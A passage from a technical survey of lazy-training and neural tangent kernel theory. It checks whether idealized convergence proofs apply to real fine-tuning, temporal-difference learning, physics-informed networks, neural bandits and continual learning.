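A short distance is also only a step towards the aim of keeping the fine-tuned network close to its linearization. Even with the penalty, the bound on the difference between their outputs grows in proportion to t. One reason is that the linearized model in the proof has no penalty. With a very large λ, the fine-tuned network stays near its pretrained outputs while the linearized model fits the labels, so their outputs grow further apart.

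In practice, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used a selective version of the penalty, which is off whenever moving farther from w₀ still reduces the loss. The distance bound can grow with t while the penalty is off. If the test applied to all the weights together, the penalty would always be off for a linearized model under gradient flow, because every part of the error shrinks steadily without overshooting. In real training, noisy gradients and Adam's rescaling make this decrease less steady, so the penalty does have an effect.

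The tests used RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA, and the theorems cover neither the loss (cross-entropy) nor the optimizer (AdamW). The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| λ | CoLA, distance moved | CoLA, gap to linearized model | CoLA, accuracy (%) | SST-2, distance moved | SST-2, gap to linearized model | SST-2, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
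| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.15 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

The penalty clearly limits how far the weights move, and up to λ = 10 it reduces accuracy only slightly. At λ = 50, accuracy is 5.1 points lower on CoLA and 2.3 points lower on SST-2 than without a penalty. The penalty has a much weaker effect on linearity. On SST-2, raising λ from 0 to 50 made the weights move 8.6 times less but reduced the gap to the linearized model by only 39 per cent, and small values of λ widened it. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their linearity results apply only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

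They also used the kernel's condition number to predict how well fine-tuning would go. This is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both, and they calculated it from 32 training examples. The calculation took 245 seconds for a large set of Yelp reviews, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. Tasks with a higher condition number tended to have lower accuracy. Within a task, the condition number was less informative. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49 and 89.56 per cent. They advise against using it to compare sets of trained weights that differ in kind or number, because the added constant should then change too.

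The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. In five random samples of training examples, the largest eigenvalue was between about 1,500 and 750,000 times the smallest. With these ratios, Chizat and colleagues' Theorem 2.4, which guarantees convergence for unlimited time, would apply only if κ were below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the best case and 5 × 10⁻¹¹ in the worst. A good starting point reduces κ, but there is no sign that it reduces κ that far.

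### Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B

RoBERTa-base is small by current standards, but Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Their theory about which positions in a text should contribute gradients depends on the kernel regime, so they checked whether the model was in it.

They first fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. No group of weights changed by more than 1.1 per cent of its initial norm on average, even in full fine-tuning, but accuracy rose from about 57 per cent to 74 per cent. Behaviour can therefore change a lot when the weights change little, so a small relative change in the weights isn't enough to prove that training was lazy. Kowsher and Chen make the same point and note that small weight changes could still rotate the kernel.

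They therefore compared kernels before and after fine-tuning, using the similarity measure on which the kernel distance is based. A value of 1 means that one kernel is a multiple of the other. On BoolQ, the similarity was above 0.95 at every layer and position they checked. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, it was between 0.92 and 0.97. Almost all of the change there came in the first of four epochs, after which the similarity moved by only 0.0015 on average. Fort and colleagues also saw kernels change fastest at the start in networks trained from scratch, but the total change here is far smaller.

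Two problems limit this as a test of lazy training. First, the kernels compare the model's hidden states at a given position, whereas the tangent kernel compares the gradients of its output with respect to all its weights. Hidden states only partly determine those gradients. Second, the similarity tests come from runs that sent gradients through only the last 100 positions of each text, so they don't cover ordinary full fine-tuning.

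The similarity measure can also stay high when the kernel changes in important ways. Kowsher and Chen report that a few directions dominate their kernels, with the sum of the eigenvalues only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest. A kernel with one eigenvalue of 1 and fifty of 0.01 has a ratio of 1.5. If fine-tuning replaced all fifty of the smaller directions with entirely new ones, the similarity would still be 0.995, even though the kernel would be very different for a task that depends on those directions.

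Kowsher and Chen write that their measurements "do not establish exact laziness" and treat the kernel theory as a guide to designing their method. With gradients sent through only the last 100 positions, the resulting method averaged 83.4 per cent accuracy across five commonsense benchmarks, compared with 83.1 per cent for all positions, and used about 10 per cent less memory.

### Where the fixed features come from

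For a pretrained model with a suitable prompt and a few dozen examples, a kernel method does about as well as fine-tuning, so there may be little reason to avoid the lazy regime in this setting. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach therefore seem to have been too sweeping when they told their reviewers that the lazy regime leads to worse performance and should be avoided.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach's main argument was about networks that start from random weights, and it still holds. Pretraining produces the kernel that succeeds in fine-tuning. When networks train from scratch, their kernels change a great deal, and much of the improvement comes from that change. Damian and colleagues' experiment showed the whole process on a small scale, with a direction learned from one task making a second task easy. A lazy-training theorem could cover learning the second task, but it couldn't explain how the network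 found the direction.

A convergence theory for fine-tuning can leave out this contribution. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) try to explain why two to five epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough. They extend the theory of early stopping in kernel regression to transformers that start from pretrained weights. If the network is wide enough and training stops at the right time, the mean squared error on the new task is at most of order 1/√N for N examples, so four times as much data halves the bound.

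Unlike Malladi and colleagues, Sun and Raskutti don't assume that the pretrained model nearly solves the task. But as the width grows, the kernel in their theory approaches a limit that depends on the architecture and not on the training data. Pretraining then improves the starting function but not the features, so it is effectively lazy too. Their theorem also requires the difference between the pretrained function and the correct one to be a combination of this fixed kernel's functions, and it applies to transformers that divide the attention scores by the dimension instead of the usual square root of the dimension. Sun and Raskutti also derive the weight-disentanglement condition for task vectors from the same framework.

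Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, do include feature learning in both stages. Their model is a linear function of its inputs in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, one per layer, with a second pair to allow for negative values. After pretraining, the first-layer weights stay and the output weights start again from a fixed size. Fine-tuning then finds the coefficients β that fit the new data with the smallest penalty, and the penalty depends on how large the weights were at the start of each stage. If p is the list of pretrained coefficients, three extreme cases are possible:

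| Fine-tuning | Penalty on the new coefficients | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| lazy, uses pretraining | Σ βᵢ²/\|pᵢ\| | reuses pretrained features |
| lazy, ignores pretraining | Σ βᵢ² | treats all inputs alike |
| feature learning, ignores pretraining | Σ \|βᵢ\| | prefers a few inputs, old or new |

The first case is kernel regression with the kernel Σ |pᵢ|xᵢx'ᵢ. The penalty for using an input coordinate is 100 times smaller if its pretrained coefficient is 100 times larger, which is why lazy fine-tuning can work so well. In the second case, fine-tuning is just as lazy, but pretraining started from such large weights that it did not usefully change the features. So even in this simple model, lazy fine-tuning succeeds only if pretraining was not lazy.

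Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights gives the full benefit of both reuse and sparsity, though intermediate choices give some of each. The best choice depends on the task. In their calculations, pretraining used 10 per cent of the input coordinates. If the new task used all of these coordinates, the network that relied most on its pretrained features did best. If it used only a tenth of them, a network that could still learn features needed fewer examples because it could pick out the relevant coordinates. When pretraining had too little data to learn its own task well, further feature learning could help even if both tasks used the same coordinates.

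Anguita and colleagues then pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Making all the initial weights larger before pretraining, which pushes a network towards laziness, reduced its accuracy after fine-tuning. Smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy, although the individual settings did not always rank in the same order. Smaller output weights at the start of fine-tuning also helped for intermediate numbers of examples. In the runs that did better, fine-tuning left fewer directions in the network's last layer, but those that remained were still aligned with the pretrained ones. They interpret this as refinement of existing features, which a strictly lazy run could not have produced.

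## Lazy-regime proofs as a justification for practical training

Many papers support a practical method with a proof that assumes lazy training. Such proofs exist for fine-tuning, recommendation systems, reinforcement learning, physics simulation and statistical inference. These papers prove a theorem about an idealized training run and assume that the real run is close enough to it. That assumption can be false even if the theorem is correct.

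Even if the assumption is true, a lazy-regime proof can't explain any advantage a network has over its own linearization, because in that regime the two make nearly the same predictions.

### Conditions to check

The proofs differ in detail, but seven points usually decide whether one applies to a given training run.

| Condition | Typical assumption or result in the proof | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
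| Width | a high power of the number of examples | far narrower |
| Learning rate | infinitely small steps, or a rate below a threshold | whatever rate works best |
| Initial output | zero or very small | random, of order 1 |
| Loss function | square loss or another strongly convex loss | often cross-entropy |
| Weight decay | none, or a pull towards the initial weights | a pull towards zero |
| Stopping time | fixed in advance, or unlimited if the kernel has no zero eigenvalue | when results stop improving |
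| Conclusion | low training loss | low test error or high reward |

If a run fails one of the first six conditions, the guarantee does not apply, but the run may still be lazy and the method may still work. Even if a run meets all six, the theorem may concern the wrong quantity.

### A worked example with the square-loss bound

For a run of K gradient steps, Theorem 2.3 of Chizat and colleagues limits the relative gap between the outputs of a network and its linearization to at most

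(K²/α) · (Lip(Dh)/Lip(h)²) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖

If training takes 1,000 steps and the last two factors equal 1, the bound is 10⁶/α, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 per cent requires α = 10⁸. A two-layer network with the usual 1/√m factor, where κ is about 1/√m, would need about 10¹⁶ neurons for the same guarantee, ignoring constants.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run with a much smaller α may also be lazy. The bound can also be very loose. For the toy model α(uv − 1) with α = 1,000 and K = 1,000, and the two Lipschitz constants measured within a distance of 1 from the start, it allows a gap of about 170 times the initial error. By that point in training, both the model and its linearization have matched the label almost exactly, so the true gap is practically zero.

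### Training a linearized twin

A more direct check is to train the linearized model with the same initial weights, batches, loss, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps as the network. One then compares their predictions on each new input, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If the predictions nearly match, the run was lazy for practical purposes. If the network does much better than the linearized model, a lazy-regime proof can't explain its success.

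Tuning the twin separately answers a different question, which is whether lazy training could have done the job as well.

A second check is to sweep over α, as Chizat and colleagues did on VGG-11. If the standard run is already lazy, the results should hardly change with α. With Adam, the learning rate has to scale as 1/α to keep the output changing at the same speed.

McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, tested their theorem using a linearized version of their network. Variational inference approximates the probability distribution of an unknown quantity, given some data, with a simpler distribution. In their version, a network maps the data to the parameters of the simpler distribution. The usual training objective, the evidence lower bound, is generally not convex even in those parameters, so optimization can end at a poor local optimum.

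McNamara and colleagues use another objective, the expected forward KL divergence, which is strictly convex in the network's output function for many common families of distributions. They prove that for any tolerance ε, there is a training time after which the loss of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network is within ε of the lowest possible. The theorem doesn't give a finite width that would suffice, but it does concern the right quantity. The training examples are fresh simulations from the statistical model, so the loss is an average over everything the model could produce, not over a fixed training set.

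Their test problem was to infer an angle from a noisy point on a circle. They trained the network and its linearization at widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 and compared the losses on 1,000 new points. The final gap shrank as the width grew, and at 1,024 the two losses were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the theory describes a network of modest size on a very simple problem.

They also tried harder problems with other architectures. In one, the network had to find the centres of five clusters in the right order. Across 100 runs, networks trained with the new objective always got the order right, while those trained with the usual one did so in only 2 or 3 per cent of runs. They didn't report results for linearized versions of these networks, so we don't know whether the networks were lazy. The convexity of the new objective may explain much of the improvement, and that part of the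 theory doesn't depend on laziness.

### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value Q(x) of taking a certain action in a certain situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Rewards one step later count for less by a factor γ, the discount factor. If the agent receives a reward r after x and then faces x', the weights change by

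−η (Q(x) − r − γQ(x')) ∇Q(x)

The update rule moves Q(x) towards r + γQ(x'), a target that depends on the network's own prediction. It treats this target as constant, so it does not follow the gradient of any loss. It converges if Q is linear in the weights but can diverge for non-linear models, so a proof that the network stays nearly linear is especially useful here.

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, gave such a proof for a two-layer ReLU network with the 1/√m factor. After each update, their algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest point within a distance B of the start if they have gone farther. Ordinary temporal-difference learning has no such step. After T updates, the mean squared distance from the best solution available to the linearized model is at most

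16(B² + σ²)/((1 − γ)²√T) + terms of order B³/√m and B^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

where σ² measures the noise in the updates. For γ = 0.99 and B = 1, the first term falls below 0.01 only after about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ updates, even without noise. Bringing 1/m^(1/4) down to 0.01 takes 10⁸ neurons. The theorem establishes convergence, but these figures are no guide to how long a real system must train. The version for Q-learning, which also improves the agent's choices, needs a further assumption that Cai and colleagues themselves call strong.

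Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, analyzed the original algorithm without the extra step. They multiplied the model by a scale factor α and proved that a large enough α prevents divergence. With γ = 0.99 and the other factors in their condition equal to 1, α must exceed about 1.9 million.

Agazzi and Lu's proof of convergence to the true values also needs at least as many parameters as there are possible situations, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for a system like AlphaGo. With fewer parameters, they prove convergence only to a local solution. In the simplest version of the algorithm with γ = 0.99, that solution's error can be up to 100 times that of the best linearized approximation, plus a term of order 1/α.

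Chizat, Oyallon and Bach also studied the mean-field scaling, under which features change. Given some technical assumptions, training under this scaling can converge only to the true values, but they could not prove that it converges. The lazy proofs are still informative because they show that a non-linear model need not diverge if it stays close enough to its starting point.

### Physics-informed networks

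A physics-informed network learns a function that solves a differential equation. Training penalizes the residual, the amount by which the function fails to satisfy the equation, at many sample points. Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and Why PINNs Fail to Train*, derived the tangent kernel for this training and proved that, for a simple linear equation, the kernel stays constant at infinite width. They used its eigenvalues to explain why some parts of the loss fall much more slowly than others, and to choose better weights for each part.

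The argument breaks down for non-linear equations. Take u' = u², whose residual is u' − u². The derivative of the residual with respect to a weight w is

∂u'/∂w − 2u · ∂u/∂w

The factor 2u changes as the network learns, so the kernel of the residual changes even if u is linear in the weights. Bonfanti, Bruno and Cipriani (2024), in *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, proved that for non-linear equations the kernel is random at the start and changes during training even at infinite width, so making the network wider does not justify assuming a fixed kernel. Liu, Zhu and Belkin found the same effect when they applied a non-linear function to a wide network's output.

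### Neural bandits

A contextual bandit is a repeated choice with limited feedback. For example, a news site chooses one of several articles for each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicked that one. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. To keep regret low, an algorithm has to balance choices that look good against uncertain ones that might turn out better.

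Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, proposed NeuralUCB, which picks the option with the highest score

predicted reward + β × uncertainty

A network predicts the reward, and its gradients provide an uncertainty estimate, which is high for options unlike those already tried. Zhou and colleagues prove that the regret after T rounds is at most of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d̃ measures how many directions the tangent kernel needs to describe all the options.

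Their algorithm meets two of the conditions in the table. Its initial output is exactly zero, and its weight penalty pulls the weights towards their starting values. However, one of the width requirements in the proof is of order T⁷L²¹ for T rounds and L layers. With 10,000 rounds and two layers, that is about 2 × 10³⁴ neurons, while the experiments with 10,000 rounds used 20. Zhou and colleagues say the requirement is probably not tight.

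The experiments also departed from the theorem by using a constant β, chosen by trial and error, instead of a value that the theorem's formula updates every round. On real datasets, the strength of the weight penalty was at most 0.1, but the theorem requires at least 1.

NeuralUCB, which trains the whole network, had lower regret in these experiments than a variant that keeps the initial tangent features fixed. Zhou and colleagues prove a comparable bound for that variant, so the theory doesn't explain why NeuralUCB does better.

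The bound can also be vacuous. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that an adversary can choose the options and rewards so that the bound grows at least in proportion to T. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no algorithm's regret can exceed T. For example, if there are 10,000 rounds with four options each, the kernel matrix of all 40,000 options is the identity, and the penalty is 1, then the effective dimension d̃ is about 2,600. This makes d̃√T about 260,000, far above the maximum regret of 10,000.

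This is a worst case, and the effective dimension can be much smaller if the kernel's eigenvalues fall quickly. Deb and colleagues give algorithms whose bounds don't depend on the effective dimension, but their proofs still assume a very wide network and a tangent kernel with no zero eigenvalue.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, set β by the theoretical formula and tested it on six standard datasets with networks of width 100 and 1,024. This setting did worse than every alternative except random choice, and often did no better than random choice. A constant β of 0.01 did best. Choosing the scale of the uncertainty by a standard Bayesian method came close and did not require knowing the best constant in advance.

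The formula explains the failure. It contains the factor

√(1 + C m^(−1/6) √(log m) L⁴ t^(7/6))

for a penalty of 1, where t is the round and C is an unknown constant. With C = 1, three layers and a width of 1,024, this factor is about 460 at round 1,000. Uncertainty then swamps the predicted reward, so the algorithm explores almost all the time. Widening the network from 100 to 1,024 hardly helps, because the term with m shrinks by less than a fifth. To bring that term below 1, the network would need about 10³⁸ neurons.

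### Faster optimization and less forgetting

Wenger and colleagues tested two other promised benefits of the kernel regime. One is faster optimization. Since a linearized network with square loss has a bowl-shaped loss, methods that take its curvature into account should be much faster than gradient descent. A 2019 theorem by Zhang, Martens and Grosse guarantees this for natural gradient descent under two conditions. The smallest eigenvalue λ of the initial kernel matrix must be positive, and the matrix of the network's derivatives must change by no more than √λ/6 within a distance of

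3 × (initial error)/√λ

from the starting weights. A small λ hurts twice. If it falls by a factor of 100, the region becomes ten times wider and the permitted change ten times smaller.

The eigenvalue condition was easy to meet, often at widths of around 500. The other condition failed in every network tested. A two-layer ReLU network violated it on just 16 artificial data points, even with ten million neurons. A wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the limit by many orders of magnitude, and adding more images widened the gap.

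These results show that the theorem doesn't apply to the networks, but they don't show that natural gradient descent is slow on them. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, so training could still be fast when they fail. Wenger and colleagues also checked the conditions at random points around the start, not along a training path. Settling whether practitioners are missing a faster method would require comparing training speeds directly.

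The other promised benefit is in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence and tends to lose accuracy on the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Previous experiments had found that wider networks forget less, and one proposed explanation was that they are lazier.

Wenger and colleagues confirmed the prediction for a shallow network that learned to recognize digits at nine different rotations. Forgetting and the relative change in the weights both fell steadily with width. For wide residual networks trained on sequences of image classes, the result depended on how long they trained. After 5 epochs per task, wider networks forgot less, mainly because they had learned less. After 50 epochs, the benefit of width had disappeared, and the weights had changed a lot at every width.

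Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, explained this by varying width and laziness separately. They divided the network's output by a number proportional to γ₀, so that a small γ₀ acts like a large α. Wider networks forgot less under the kernel scaling, but not under μP, where features keep changing at any width. Graldi and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment and found that longer training with reasonably large learning rates moved the tangent kernel further from its initial value. Lazy networks therefore do forget less, as the kernel theory predicted, but it was a mistake to assume that a wide network is still lazy after 50 epochs.

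Laziness also makes new tasks harder to learn. When networks learned CIFAR-10 classes two at a time, average accuracy was highest at γ₀ of about 0.1, between the extremes of lazy training and strong feature learning. The best value was the same at every width, so one can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. When the tasks were more alike, more feature learning was better. With 40 classes per task, the network learned its features mostly on the first task and then changed them little, much as a pretrained model does in fine-tuning.

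### What an idealized proof is good for

Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, describe a more modest use of kernel theory, which is to take a problem that is too hard to solve for neural networks, solve a version of it for the tangent kernel, then transfer the solution to a network "and hope it works". They report that this works for data distillation (compressing a large training set into a few artificial examples), data-poisoning attacks, pruning and the choice of architecture.

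Kernel regression helps with data distillation because it has an explicit formula for its predictions. One can differentiate this formula with respect to the training examples and adjust them until the predictions improve. Doing the same for a network would mean tracing every example's effect through thousands of training steps. After creating the artificial examples with the kernel, one can train an ordinary network on them and measure its accuracy. This experiment justifies the method whether or not the network was lazy.

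Wenger and colleagues argue that laziness is a flawed explanation of why methods derived from the kernel regime work at practical widths, but they don't claim that these methods always perform badly.

A simplified model can also expose a failure that carries over to real networks. Cagnetta and colleagues give an example in which each input has d coordinates, only one of which is non-zero. That coordinate is either +1 or −1, and its value is the label. In linear regression trained by gradient descent, rotating all the training and test inputs together doesn't change the predictions, so only the angles between inputs matter. With fewer than d/2 training examples, more than half of new inputs are perpendicular to every training input. The model's predictions for these are no better than chance, so its overall error rate exceeds 25 per cent.

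The same symmetry holds for a fully-connected network of any depth with Gaussian initial weights, because rotating the inputs is equivalent to rotating the first-layer weights. Such a network therefore needs at least about d/2 examples, whether or not it learns features, while a convolutional network can learn from a number of examples that doesn't grow with d.
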